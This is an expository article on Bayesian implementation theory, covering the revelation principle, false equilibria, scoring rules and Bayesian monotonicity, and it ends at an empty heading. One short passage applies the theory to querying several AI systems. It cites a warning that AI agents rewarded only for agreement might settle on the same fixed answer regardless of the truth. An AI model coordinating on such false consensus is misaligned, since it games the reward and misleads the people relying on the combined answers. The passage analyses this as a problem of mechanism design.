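# Getting the truth from several informed reporters: Bayesian monotonicity, virtual monotonicity and approximate implementation

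## Several reporters, private information and one decision

Implementation theory is a branch of economics about collective decisions in which the right choice depends on facts scattered among the participants and known only to them. The participants have their own interests, so they may distort or invent what they report. Economists in the field study which decision rules a designer can still carry out by fixing in advance what each participant may say and what will follow from it.

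The subject belongs to mechanism design, in which economists treat institutions as games whose rules someone can choose. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described an institution as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Participants may gain by lying, as when farmers who must share the cost of a drainage system understate what drainage is worth to them. Hurwicz brought such incentives into the theory in 1972. Another difficulty is that the same rules can support several stable patterns of behaviour, only some of which lead to the right outcome. Eric Maskin gave the first general answer to this problem in 1977, assuming that the participants know everything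 relevant about one another. Over the next fifteen years or so, other economists extended his results to participants who each know something the others don't.

### The model

The setup in Serrano and Vohra's *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation* (2002) covers most of what follows. It has a finite group of reporters, whom economists usually call "agents". Each reporter has private information and sends a message to the designer. The designer lacks this information, fixes the rules in advance, and must keep to them after hearing the messages.

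Reporter i's type, tᵢ, is everything it privately knows, including its tastes, the evidence it has seen and its beliefs about the other reporters. A state t is the list of all the reporters' types, and t₋ᵢ is the same list without reporter i's type. Each reporter starts with a prior qᵢ, a probability distribution over the states. Once it learns its own type, it updates to qᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ), the probability of the others' types given its own. Serrano and Vohra let the reporters' priors differ, provided that all the reporters agree on which states are possible.

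The designer chooses from a set of outcomes, or from lotteries over those outcomes. Reporter i's utility from outcome a in state t is uᵢ(a, t). The designer wants the result to follow a rule f (a "social choice function" in the literature), which assigns an outcome or a lottery to each state. Two rules that differ only in states that cannot occur count as the same rule.

A reporter has to judge a rule while knowing only its own type. Its interim utility is the expected utility at that moment:

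Uᵢ(f | tᵢ) = Σ qᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(f(t), t), summed over all the t₋ᵢ.

"Interim" refers to the time after a reporter learns its own type and before it learns anyone else's. Nearly every condition in the theory compares interim utilities.

A mechanism consists of a set of messages for each reporter and an outcome for each combination of messages. The messages need not be about types. They can be bids, votes, whole numbers or requests for a particular outcome, and some mechanisms in the literature use all of these at once. A reporter's strategy specifies which message it sends for each type it might have. In a Bayesian equilibrium, no type of any reporter can raise its interim utility by changing its own message while everyone else keeps to their strategies. Serrano and Vohra consider only pure strategies, in which each type sends one message and does not randomise. Some of their results depend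 on this restriction.

In a direct mechanism each reporter simply names a type, true or false, and the designer applies the rule f to the named types. The rule is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium of this direct mechanism. Written out, for every reporter i, every true type tᵢ and every false claim tᵢ′,

Σ qᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(f(t₋ᵢ, tᵢ), t) ≥ Σ qᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(f(t₋ᵢ, tᵢ′), t).

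The false claim changes the outcome on the right-hand side, but the utility and beliefs are still those of the true type. On both sides, the *other* reporters are assumed to tell the truth.

### The revelation principle

The designer could use any mechanism, with any set of messages. The revelation principle narrows the search to incentive compatible direct mechanisms, because for any equilibrium of any mechanism, one of these has a truthful equilibrium that gives the same outcome in every state. Allan Gibbard formulated a first version in 1973, several economists independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form.

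To prove this, take a mechanism and one of its equilibria, in which a reporter of type t sends the message m(t). In a new mechanism, each reporter states a type, and a claim to be t′ is entered into the original mechanism as the message m(t′). If a reporter of type t could gain by claiming to be t′, it could also have gained in the original mechanism by sending m(t′) instead of m(t), and the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it produces the same outcomes as the original equilibrium.

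It follows that no mechanism can implement a rule that is not incentive compatible. A designer who wants to know the limits of what is possible therefore only has to look for the best incentive compatible rule.

But the proof carries only one equilibrium over from the original mechanism to the direct mechanism. The direct mechanism may have other equilibria, including some that the original lacked. Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, call this a "serious caveat" and trace it to the definition of incentive compatibility, which restricts a reporter's incentives when all the others are honest but not when any of them lie.

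Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives a game that isolates the difficulty. Two reporters each have a type, 0 or 1, drawn independently with equal probability, and each reports 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if one tells the truth and the other lies. Both telling the truth and both lying are strict equilibria, because a reporter who deviates alone gets −1 instead of 0. The designer does well in one equilibrium and badly in the other, but the reporters' payoffs don't favour the one she prefers.

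Whitmeyer then gives each reporter a third message, C, and picks the payoffs so that C is always better than a false report and, once nobody reports falsely, the truth is better than C. The only equilibrium left is the truthful one, in which nobody sends C. No direct mechanism does as well here, because it gives each reporter only as many messages as he has types. Whitmeyer uses such games to prove a general result. Suppose the value a designer places on a mechanism lies between the values of its worst and best equilibria and varies continuously with the set of equilibrium payoffs. Then she can replace mechanisms with truthful direct ones without loss in every environment only if she always values a mechanism by its best equilibrium. He therefore calls the revelation principle a "principle of optimism".

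### Partial and full implementation

A designer who accepts that optimism needs only partial implementation, which means that the mechanism has *an* equilibrium that gives the outcome the rule prescribes. Otherwise the designer needs full implementation, which means that the mechanism has an equilibrium and *every* equilibrium gives the prescribed outcome in every state that can occur. An equilibrium whose outcome departs from the rule in some possible state is a false equilibrium. Palfrey (1995), in his survey *Implementation Theory*, divides the requirement for full implementation into incentive compatibility and uniqueness. Uniqueness here applies to outcomes, so a mechanism can have several equilibria as long as they all give the same outcome in each state.

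False equilibria arise in ordinary institutions as well as in specially built games. In a double auction, a seller and a buyer each name a price, and they trade at a price in between if the buyer's is higher. The Academy cites work showing that this auction has infinitely many equilibria, some as efficient as private information allows and some with no gains from trade. When divisible goods are auctioned at a uniform price, bidders can split them at a very low price, each bidding aggressively for anything less than its expected share to deter the others from competing for it. The economist Paul Klemperer, whom the Academy cites, says this sort of implicit collusion has plagued real auctions, including the British electricity market. The same thing can happen in elections. If everyone believes that a candidate has no chance, a vote for that candidate is wasted, so people vote for someone else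 and the candidate loses.

The equilibrium conditions alone give the truthful equilibrium no priority. Reporters will probably sometimes find it without help, since telling the truth may seem the obvious way to answer a question, but that is a prediction about behaviour that has to come from outside the model.

### What the reporters know, and what they care about

The difficulty of the problem depends first on how much the reporters know about each other. Maskin studied complete information, where every reporter knows the whole state and only the designer does not. Under incomplete information, each reporter knows its own type and has only probabilities for the others' types.

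With complete information and at least three reporters, making truth an equilibrium is almost trivial, as Palfrey shows with what he calls the agreement mechanism. Each reporter names the entire state. If all of them, or all but one, name the same state, the designer carries out what the rule prescribes for it. Otherwise she imposes a fixed, arbitrary outcome. When everyone else tells the truth, a single reporter can't change the outcome by lying, so truth is an equilibrium for every rule, whatever the reporters want. This solves the incentive half of the problem but not the uniqueness half, because the same reasoning applies to any lie that all the reporters tell together, which makes *every* unanimous message an equilibrium in *every* state.

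With incomplete information, the incentive half of the problem also becomes difficult. The agreement mechanism works because the other reporters can outvote anyone who lies about something they all know. They cannot do this if each reporter alone knows its type. Palfrey and Srivastava assume that the others cannot rule out any of a reporter's possible types, even by pooling everything they know.

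Under private values, a reporter's utility depends only on the outcome and its own type. For example, a bidder who wants a painting for his own wall knows what it is worth to him, whatever the other bidders know. Palfrey and Srivastava use "common values" broadly, to cover cases where a reporter's utility may also depend on the other reporters' types. Their example is an auction of oil leases, in which each bidder has a private estimate of how much oil is in the ground. The oil is worth the same to whoever wins it, and a bidder who saw the other estimates would revise his own. Asking several experts the same factual question is closer to the oil auction than to the painting example.

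### Three reporters and a majority

Palfrey and Srivastava devised a common-values example to show how hard it can be to eliminate a false equilibrium, and Serrano and Vohra later used it to show what approximation can achieve. Each of three reporters independently has type tb with probability q and type ta otherwise. The example requires q² to be above one half, as it is when q = 0.8. Option a is right if at least two reporters have type ta, and option b is right if at least two have type tb. Everyone gets 1 if the designer picks the right option and 0 if she doesn't.

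The reporters have no conflict of interest with each other or with the designer in any state, and all that anyone lacks is information. One can think of the types as clues, where the truth is whatever most of the clues point to and clues for b are more common.

Suppose the designer ignored the reporters and always picked the same option. A reporter of type ta knows that b is right only if both of the others have type tb, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A reporter of type tb knows that a is right only if both of the others have type ta, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The interim utilities of the two fixed options are therefore:

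| Reporter's own type | Always a | Always b |
|---|---|---|
| ta | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| tb | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Both types prefer "always b", because even a reporter holding a clue for a expects the other two clues to outweigh it. Their preferences differ only in strength.

Suppose the designer uses majority rule. Each reporter names its type, and she picks the option that matches the majority of the named types. If all three are truthful, the choice is right in every state and everyone gets 1, the highest payoff available. If one reporter lies while the other two are truthful, the choice changes only when the other two have different types, which happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The choice is then wrong, so lying lowers the reporter's expected payoff from 1 to 0.68. Majority rule is therefore incentive compatible.

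But suppose every reporter always says tb, whatever its type. The designer then picks b, and no single reporter can change that because the other two still form a majority. A reporter of type ta gets 0.64 whether it lies or tells the truth, and one of type tb gets 0.96 either way. Nobody can gain by changing its own message, so this is an equilibrium too. However, the designer now picks b even in the states where a is right. Those states have a total probability of 0.104 (0.096 for exactly two reporters of type ta and 0.008 for three), so about one decision in ten is wrong, although the reporters together had enough information to get every decision right.

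A designer who sees only one decision would have trouble noticing this, because honest reporters would also all report tb whenever all three have type tb, which happens 51% of the time.

Anyone who asks several AI systems about something hard to check, and acts on their combined answers, has set up a mechanism of this kind and may likewise get answers that agree without being true. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) proves a revelation principle for several AI agents but leaves robust full implementation to future work. It also warns that agents whose rewards only penalise disagreement might "choose the same fixed action".

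In the literature, a plan such as "every reporter always claims to be tb" is called a deception. It lists, for each type a reporter might really have, the type the reporter pretends to be. Some deceptions, such as "everyone always says ta", are easy to deal with. This one is also an equilibrium under majority rule, and a much worse one, because the designer always picks a and is right in only 10.4% of cases. She can break it by adding one message that makes her pick b no matter what the other reporters say. Both types want to send that message if everyone else is saying ta, because they prefer "always b" to "always a", but neither wants to if everyone else is honest, because honesty gives a payoff of 1 and the message gives 0.64 or 0.96.

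Adding messages to the mechanism cannot eliminate the equilibrium in which everyone always says tb. Palfrey and Srivastava prove this for every mechanism that has an equilibrium with the majority outcome. If each reporter always sends the message it would send as type tb in that equilibrium, the outcome is b. A lone deviator can only make outcome a more likely, which neither type wants. Majority rule fails Bayesian monotonicity, the condition a rule must meet before a designer can rule out its false equilibria. However, Serrano and Vohra show that rules arbitrarily close to majority rule can be fully implemented.

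In this false equilibrium, reporters of type ta lie even though they are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Palfrey and Srivastava ask whether such an equilibrium is plausible, and their answer depends on whether values are private or common. They also study a private-values version of the example, in which a reporter of type ta likes a and one of type tb likes b. Under majority rule in this version, naming one's true type is never worse than lying, whatever the others do, and is sometimes better, so lying is weakly dominated. If reporters never use weakly dominated strategies, this version no longer has the false equilibrium. Palfrey and Srivastava's main theorem extends this result to every incentive compatible rule under private values, given at least three reporters and some mild conditions on preferences, although the mechanism they build for it is far more complicated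 than a vote.

With common values the complaint fails. If one reporter always says ta and another always says tb, the third decides the outcome alone. When its type is ta, it believes b is right with probability 0.64, so it does better by saying tb. Lying is therefore the best reply to some strategies the others might use, which means it is not weakly dominated. Palfrey and Srivastava prove that with the common-values payoffs, no mechanism at all makes the majority outcome the only equilibrium outcome, even among reporters who avoid every weakly dominated strategy.

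## When truthful reporting can be an equilibrium

In the example with three reporters, majority rule was incentive compatible, and its only defect was the false equilibrium. Many other rules are not incentive compatible, because some reporter would lie even if all the others were honest. The revelation principle implies that such a rule can't be implemented, whatever messages reporters are allowed to send. Stricter notions of equilibrium don't help either. For instance, an equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy is still a Bayesian equilibrium, so the same proof applies.

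Approximate implementation still requires incentive compatibility, although it does help against false equilibria. Suppose a designer can implement rules as close as she likes to a rule f. Each of these rules is incentive compatible, so telling the truth gives every type at least as much expected utility as any lie. Expected utilities change only slightly when the probabilities of the outcomes change slightly, so if the inequality holds for rules ever closer to f, it also holds for f. This is why incentive compatibility remains a necessary condition in Serrano and Vohra's theorem on approximate implementation.

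When the designer only has to approve or reject something, the inequality becomes simpler. Let p(t₋ᵢ, tᵢ′) be the probability that she approves when the others report t₋ᵢ and reporter i reports tᵢ′. Let vᵢ(t) be what reporter i gains in state t if she approves rather than rejects. The rule is incentive compatible if, for every true type tᵢ and every false claim tᵢ′,

Σ qᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · vᵢ(t) · [p(t₋ᵢ, tᵢ) − p(t₋ᵢ, tᵢ′)] ≥ 0, summed over all the t₋ᵢ.

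The bracketed term is how much honesty changes the chance of approval. The reporter weights this change by the probability of each state, given its own type, and by the value it places on approval in that state. The condition is that no type expects to gain by swapping the approvals that follow an honest report for those that follow a lie.

Because the claim affects only p, the designer can give two types a strict reason to report differently only if the types differ in their beliefs or preferences. But she can attach any outcome, including a punishment, to a combination of reports that honest reporters could never produce, since impossible states don't count.

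### A reporter who always wants approval

Suppose a manufacturer knows whether his machine is safe and wants the designer to approve it either way. Approval is worth v > 0 to him whatever the other reporters know, his type is independent of theirs, and the designer can't pay him. Let P(t′) be the chance of approval after he reports t′, averaged over the honest reports of the others. Because of independence, he calculates the same P whatever his true type is. For any two types t and t′, incentive compatibility then requires

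v · P(t) ≥ v · P(t′) and v · P(t′) ≥ v · P(t), so P(t) = P(t′).

Truthful reporting can be an equilibrium only if the chance of approval is the same after every report. This holds even if v depends on the manufacturer's own type, because v appears on both sides of each inequality. If the manufacturer is the only reporter, his information is therefore useless to the designer.

If there are other reporters, she can still use his report to decide *which* of their reports lead to approval, as long as his report doesn't change the average chance of approval. Say two suppliers each make a part in one of two sizes, with equal probability, and she wants to approve only if the parts fit together. Each supplier has a one-in-two chance of approval whichever size he reports, so neither gains by lying. But she can't approve more often after good news than after bad, which is what she would usually want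 to do.

The proof depends on v being unrelated to what the others know. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it is related. Two reporters each have an independent signal of −1, 0 or 1, all equally likely. Approval is worth the sum of the signals to the designer and the sum plus 3 to each reporter, so the reporters want approval in every state. If the designer ignores the reports, she gets 0 on average whatever she does. Suppose she rejects when the reported sum is negative, approves when it is zero, and approves with probability one third when it is positive. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and she gets 4/27 on average, a third of what she would get if she saw the signals herself.

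In this example the chance of approval rises with the report, from 1/3 after −1 to 4/9 after 0 and 5/9 after 1. A reporter with signal −1 could improve its chances by claiming 0. It would gain approval when the other signal is 0, but would often lose it when the other signal is 1, which is when approval is worth more. With these numbers the gain and the loss cancel exactly.

### Information that the others already have

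In *Implementation in differential information economies*, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (1986) studied reporters with non-exclusive information, meaning that the others could work out what any one reporter knows by pooling their own information. If everyone else is honest, only a reporter's true type fits the others' reports, so any lie produces a combination of reports that honest reporters could never produce. The designer can therefore punish it.

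How well this works depends on whether she can tell who lied. In Palfrey's agreement mechanism, she can ignore the one report that disagrees with the others. More generally, she can correct a single lie if every two possible states differ in the types of at least three reporters, because only one possible state can then be reached by changing at most one report.

Suppose three reporters each hold a 0 or a 1 and everyone knows that the sum is even. Any two of them can together work out the third's number, but if the reported sum is odd, any of the three could be the liar. Since the designer can't tell who lied, she needs an outcome that all three dislike. Rejection works if they all want approval, but if one always wants approval and another always wants rejection, she can't punish both. The problem is easier in an economy with goods to hand out, because she can give everyone nothing.

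Non-exclusive information is also fragile. If reporters sometimes misread the facts, honest reports will occasionally contradict each other, so a contradiction no longer proves that anyone lied. Non-exclusive information also doesn't rule out false equilibria. *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (McLean and Postlewaite, 1999) points out that the condition is sufficient for full implementation only when the rule also satisfies Bayesian monotonicity.

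### Scoring a report by the belief it implies

If payments are possible, the designer might pay the manufacturer for admitting that his machine is unsafe. A payment equal to the value of approval would make him indifferent between the two reports. But approval may be worth more to him when the machine is unsafe, perhaps because he has no other way to get rid of it. Then no fixed payment works, because a payment large enough to make him admit the fault would also make him call a safe machine unsafe.

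The designer can do better if a reporter's information is correlated with someone else's. A geologist who finds signs of oil will expect other geologists to find them too, so her information affects what she expects them to report. The designer can treat each report as a forecast of the other reports and pay for its accuracy, without learning whether there is oil.

Write b(s | t) for the probability that a reporter of type t gives to the others having types s. If the reporter claims to be t′ and the others report s, let the designer pay it the quadratic score

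S(t′, s) = 2 · b(s | t′) − Σ b(r | t′)², summed over all r.

The payment is higher when someone of the claimed type would have thought the others' reports likely. The subtracted term, which doesn't depend on the others' reports, keeps a reporter from profiting merely by claiming a type with very confident beliefs.

Suppose the others are honest. By claiming t′, a reporter of true type t expects to earn 2 Σ b(s | t) · b(s | t′) − Σ b(s | t′)². By telling the truth it expects to earn Σ b(s | t)². The expected loss from lying is the difference:

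Σ b(s | t)² − 2 Σ b(s | t) · b(s | t′) + Σ b(s | t′)² = Σ [b(s | t) − b(s | t′)]².

This is the squared distance between the two beliefs, which is zero only if they are the same. Let D be the smallest such distance between any two types, and let G be the most a reporter could gain by lying without payments. Multiplying the score by G/D makes honesty an equilibrium for any rule and any reporter preferences.

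McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems*, use a "spherical" score, which divides the probability b(s | t′) by the length of the belief vector. The loss from lying is proportional to the squared distance between the reporter's beliefs given the true and reported signals, after rescaling both to length one. They prove that payments based on this score can make honesty an equilibrium when the designer wants the outcome with the highest total value, provided that different signals give a reporter different beliefs.

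The payments can become very large. Suppose an honest inspector also reports on the machine. The manufacturer thinks the inspector will call it safe with probability 70% if it is safe and 40% if it isn't. The squared distance between these beliefs is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so if approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, the designer must multiply the score by about 5.6 to offset the gain from lying. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the squared distance is only 0.0008 and the multiplier is 1,250. The manufacturer's payment then differs by 50 times the value of approval depending on what the inspector reports.

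### Crémer and McLean's auctions

*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) characterises the cases in which a seller can use correlated information both to get honest reports from bidders and to earn as much on average as if he knew what each bidder was willing to pay. The bidders must be willing to take part, even though they keep no profit on average.

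Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, describe how the seller does this. He attaches a lottery to each claimed type, with prizes and losses that depend on the other bidders' reports. The lottery has an expected value of zero for a bidder who has that type and a negative expected value for one who pretends to have it. Such lotteries exist if no type's belief about the other bidders is a weighted average of the beliefs of the same bidder's other types.

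To see why this condition is necessary, suppose a bidder has three possible types, whose beliefs about the chance of a high rival bid are 20%, 50% and 80%. The middle belief is an even mixture of the outer two. A lottery that loses money on average under both outer beliefs also loses money under the middle one, so the middle type would lose by being honest. With the quadratic score, all three types would still be honest because their beliefs differ, but the seller could not take all the profit. Kosenok and Severinov note that Crémer and McLean's condition holds for almost all probability distributions if there are at least three bidders and none has more types than there are combinations of the others' types.

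So almost any correlation, however slight, seems to remove the advantage of private information. Critics have objected to several of the assumptions behind this result. The most obvious objection concerns the size of the payments. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), Robert showed that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. It also fails in standard auctions, where a bidder's payment depends only on the bids.

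The designer also has to know what each type believes, because she computes the payments from those beliefs. *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* considers an auctioneer who trusts her estimate of the distribution of bidders' valuations but not her estimate of the distribution of their beliefs. It gives a condition on the valuations under which a mechanism that makes honesty optimal for each bidder, whatever the others do, does at least as well as any other in the worst case.

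A designer who knows the types' beliefs can still separate them by scoring only if those beliefs differ. Two manufacturers may expect the same report from the inspector but value approval differently, and whatever they report then earns both the same expected score. Kosenok and Severinov assume that each belief goes with exactly one set of preferences. They find this plausible for firms competing for mineral rights, where the same geological signal determines both a firm's expected profit and its beliefs about its rivals. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, consider a family of priors that includes all mixtures of its members. They show that if the assumption fails under even one prior in the family, full surplus extraction is impossible for almost all of them.

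Someone also has to fund the payments or collect them. Kosenok and Severinov explain that if the reporters must pay each other, a reporter who receives another's penalties may lie to make the other's honest report look false. A score of this kind also makes honesty the best reply only when the other reporters are honest, so removing equilibria with false reports requires payments designed for that purpose.

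### Many reporters with little influence each

Small payments are enough if a reporter has little to gain by lying. McLean and Postlewaite measure this by informational size. Suppose the designer uses all the reports to work out a probability for each possible state of the world. A reporter's informational size is the smallest ε such that no lie by any of its types has more than an ε chance of shifting these probabilities by more than ε in total. Non-exclusive information corresponds roughly to size zero. A reporter with small informational size may still know a great deal, provided the others know it too.

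In their example, three sellers each have one unit of a good, and the right price is either high or low, with equal probability. Each seller sees a signal that is right with probability a, independently of the others' signals once the state is given. All of them would like the designer to believe that the price should be high. She goes by the majority of their reports and pays each seller as follows:

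| Majority report | Seller agrees with it | Seller disagrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 22 | 21 |
| Low | 6 | 5 |

Suppose a seller with a low signal reports "high". If the other two disagree, which has probability 2a(1 − a), his report decides the majority and he gets 22 instead of 6. If both others report "high", which has probability a(1 − a), he gains 1, and if both report "low", he loses 1. Honesty therefore gives him a higher expected payoff when 36a(1 − a) is below 1, so the signals must be right more than about 97% of the time. The loss of 1 can then outweigh the gain of 16 because the others rarely disagree.

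McLean and Postlewaite (2015) show that the payments can be arbitrarily small if each reporter's informational size is small enough compared with the differences between its beliefs after different signals. McLean and Postlewaite (2002), in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, show that even the *total* of the payments goes to zero when the number of reporters grows in a suitable way.

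A designer who has no money to offer can use the decision itself as a reward. Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2008), in *Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, imagine a commander whose field officers know roughly how strong the enemy is but may want to avoid battle however strong it is. He asks each officer whether the enemy is strong or weak and which action the officer would prefer. Usually he acts on the majority's assessment. With a small probability, he instead picks one officer at random and compares that officer's assessment with the majority's. If the two agree, the commander takes the action the officer prefers, and otherwise he chooses an action at random.

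If the others are honest, a reporter has the best chance of agreeing with the majority by being honest too. A lie can change the majority only if the others are evenly split. This scheme works even for reporters who always want approval, because here their information is correlated. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and each reporter has a clue that is right 90% of the time. With three reporters, the other two are split 18% of the time, and the designer has to use scrutiny in about 63% of decisions to make honesty worthwhile. With eleven reporters, the other ten are evenly split only 0.15% of the time, and scrutiny in about 4% of decisions is enough. Half the decisions made under scrutiny are wrong, so scrutiny causes about 31 wrong decisions per hundred with three reporters and 2 with eleven.

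Gerardi and colleagues prove that the distortion can be made as small as desired if there are at least three experts with sufficiently accurate signals, or if there are enough experts, even inaccurate ones. Each expert's chance of scrutiny is inversely proportional to the number of experts, so the reward for honesty shrinks as experts are added, but the effect of a single report on the decision shrinks faster. The designer needs to know only a lower bound on how accurate the experts' signals are, not what the experts want.

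Adding reporters doesn't help as much if they divide up the same information. In Best and colleagues' general model, the total amount of information stays fixed as the number of reporters grows, so each holds a smaller, independent piece that nobody else can check. The optimal mechanism comes to resemble one in which the designer approves a project if the reported total is middling and rejects it if the total is low or extremely high. She has to reject some of the best projects to deter exaggeration, and her loss compared with full information does not vanish as reporters are added.

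Gerardi and colleagues also discuss the weak points of their scheme. It comes close to the desired rule with high probability, but in some unlikely cases the decision may be quite different. The commander must keep to the scheme after hearing the reports, even though he would then rather follow the majority than let one officer decide. If information is costly to gather, officers who hardly affect the decision have little reason to gather it. Groups smaller than a majority gain nothing by colluding if the signals are accurate enough. But it might also be an equilibrium for all the officers to report a strong enemy whatever they have seen, and they might all prefer this to the honest equilibrium.

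## Bayesian monotonicity: the condition for ruling out false equilibria

Payments and extra reporters can make honesty an equilibrium without removing the false equilibria. The designer can't directly punish a lie that all the reporters tell together, because she sees only their messages, and a group that lies consistently may send messages that an honest group could have sent. She can instead offer one reporter an extra message that gets him a better outcome when the others are lying but not when they are honest. Bayesian monotonicity is the condition that such an offer exists for every lie that changes the outcome.

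In a small example from Palfrey and Srivastava, two people divide a stock of two goods. The first has one of two equally likely types, and the second has no private information. The designer wants division A if the first person has type 1 and division B if he has type 2. Type 1 prefers A, type 2 is indifferent, and the second person prefers B. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is always claiming type 1, which always leads to A.

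The designer lets the second person send a message N, which swaps the two divisions. If the first person always claims type 1, N turns A into B, so the second person sends it and the false claim is no longer part of an equilibrium. If the first person is honest, the second gets A half the time and B half the time with or without N, so he has no reason to send it. The new mechanism has another equilibrium, in which the first person always names the wrong type and the second sends N, but the two reversals cancel, so the outcome is still right.

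### The condition

A deception α gives each reporter i a function αᵢ, so that a reporter whose true type is tᵢ pretends to be αᵢ(tᵢ). At least one type of one reporter must be lying. If the designer applies f to the false reports, she gets the rule f∘α, whose outcome in state t is f(α(t)). Its interim utility is

Uᵢ(f∘α | tᵢ) = Σ qᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(f(α(t)), t), summed over all the t₋ᵢ.

The reporters receive the outcome for the state they pretend to be in, but evaluate it using their utility and beliefs in the true state. Some deceptions are harmless because f∘α and f agree in every state that can occur, for instance when f gives the same outcome for a reporter's true type as for the type reported.

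A rule f satisfies Bayesian monotonicity if, for every deception α that does change the outcome in some possible state, there are a reporter i, a type tᵢ and an alternative rule y such that

(1) Uᵢ(y∘α | tᵢ) > Uᵢ(f∘α | tᵢ), and

(2) Uᵢ(f | tᵢ′) ≥ Uᵢ(y* | tᵢ′) for every type tᵢ′ of reporter i,

where y* is y with reporter i's own report fixed at αᵢ(tᵢ).

We can read y as an objection. Inequality (1) means that when everyone follows the deception, type tᵢ would rather have the designer apply y than f to the false reports. Inequality (2) means that when everyone is honest, no type of reporter i prefers y to f. It has to hold for *every* type because the designer can't tell which type is objecting. If it failed for one type, that type would also object to honest reports, and offering y would destroy the equilibrium she wants to keep. Inequality (2) allows indifference, as with the message N.

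The objector's own report is fixed in (2) because the objection takes the place of a report. The designer's response to the objection can then depend only on what the others report. Serrano and Vohra point out that one can always choose a y that doesn't vary with the objector's type.

Checking every deception is impractical except in the smallest cases. Three reporters with two types each have 63 deceptions, and five reporters with four types each have more than a trillion. Incentive compatibility makes most of these checks unnecessary. Suppose that under α some type of reporter i could gain in the direct mechanism by naming t″ instead of the type α prescribes. Let y apply f as if reporter i had named t″. Then (1) holds by assumption, and (2) holds because no type gains by naming t″ when the others are honest. So only deceptions that are equilibria of the direct mechanism need to be checked.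 Yan (2025) states this as a lemma in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*.

### Why every mechanism needs it

Suppose a mechanism fully implements f. Let g be the function that turns messages into outcomes, and let σ be an equilibrium that gives the right outcome, so that g(σ(t)) = f(t).

1. Take a deception α that changes the outcome. Let each type tᵢ send the message σᵢ(αᵢ(tᵢ)), which is what the type it pretends to be would have sent. The outcome in state t is then g(σ(α(t))) = f(α(t)).
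2. This differs from f(t) in some possible state. Since the mechanism has no false equilibria, these strategies can't be an equilibrium, and some type tᵢ must gain by sending a different message, m.
3. Let y(t) = g(m, σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)), the outcome when reporter i sends m and the others follow σ. If reporter i sends m while the others follow the deception, the outcome is y(α(t)). Type tᵢ gains from this, which is inequality (1).
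4. Since σ is an equilibrium, no type tᵢ′ gains by sending m while the others follow σ. That would replace f with y, and y doesn't depend on reporter i's own type, so this is inequality (2).

The proof puts no restriction on the messages, so a designer can't avoid the condition by using a cleverer mechanism. However, the pretended state α(t) may be one that can't occur. Full implementation doesn't fix the outcome in such states, so there f has to stand for whatever outcome the mechanism gives.

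The designer needs Bayesian monotonicity as well as incentive compatibility. Jackson (1991), in *Bayesian Implementation*, proves that in economic environments with at least three reporters, the two conditions together are also enough to implement a single rule.

### Maskin monotonicity

The condition descends from the one Maskin found for complete information, where the lie to worry about is that in state t all the reporters act as if the state were s. A rule f satisfies Maskin monotonicity if, whenever f(s) ≠ f(t), there are a reporter i and an outcome b such that

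uᵢ(f(s), s) ≥ uᵢ(b, s) and uᵢ(b, t) > uᵢ(f(s), t).

In state t but not in state s, reporter i would rather have b than what the lie produces. So when everyone else claims that the state is s, the designer can safely let reporter i have b on request, because reporter i would not want b if the claim were true.

The rule must therefore choose the same outcome in any two states where everyone has the same preferences. Suppose three inspectors all know whether a machine is safe, and all of them want it approved either way. The agreement mechanism makes honesty an equilibrium, but no mechanism can fully implement "approve only if safe", because the inspectors have the same incentives whether or not the machine is safe.

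With private information, an objector has to compare two whole rules instead of two outcomes in a state it knows. It does this by averaging over the other reporters' types, which it can't observe. The designer's task is harder too, because she has to consider every type the objector might have. With complete information, the other reporters name the whole state, including the objector's preferences, so she only has to check that the objector wouldn't want b in that state.

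### From 1986 to 1991

Postlewaite and Schmeidler extended Maskin's idea to reporters with different but non-exclusive information. Serrano and Vohra credit them with showing that Bayesian monotonicity is necessary.

Palfrey and Srivastava extended the analysis to information that only one reporter holds. They derived the condition by adding one message for one reporter to the direct mechanism, much as in the example of the two goods. In another 1989 paper, on exchange economies, they found sufficient conditions for full implementation. According to Serrano and Vohra, these were a weakened form of incentive compatibility and a variant of Bayesian monotonicity, and a gap remained between the necessary and sufficient conditions.

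Jackson closed the gap with a slightly stronger definition of Bayesian monotonicity. He also allowed externalities, so reporters could care about what the others receive. Four years later Duggan (1995), in *Bayesian Implementation*, proved Jackson's results without any assumptions about the reporters' sets of types, preferences or beliefs, provided the environment satisfies two weak conditions he calls invariance and independence.

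Much of this work concerns sets of acceptable rules, where the designer wants a mechanism whose equilibria give all the rules in the set and no others. Jackson then needs a further condition, closure. Suppose the states are divided into two groups, and it is always common knowledge among the reporters which group they are in. Closure requires that if one acceptable rule is used in the first group and another in the second, the combined rule is also acceptable. A set containing only one rule always satisfies closure.

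### Rules for exchange economies

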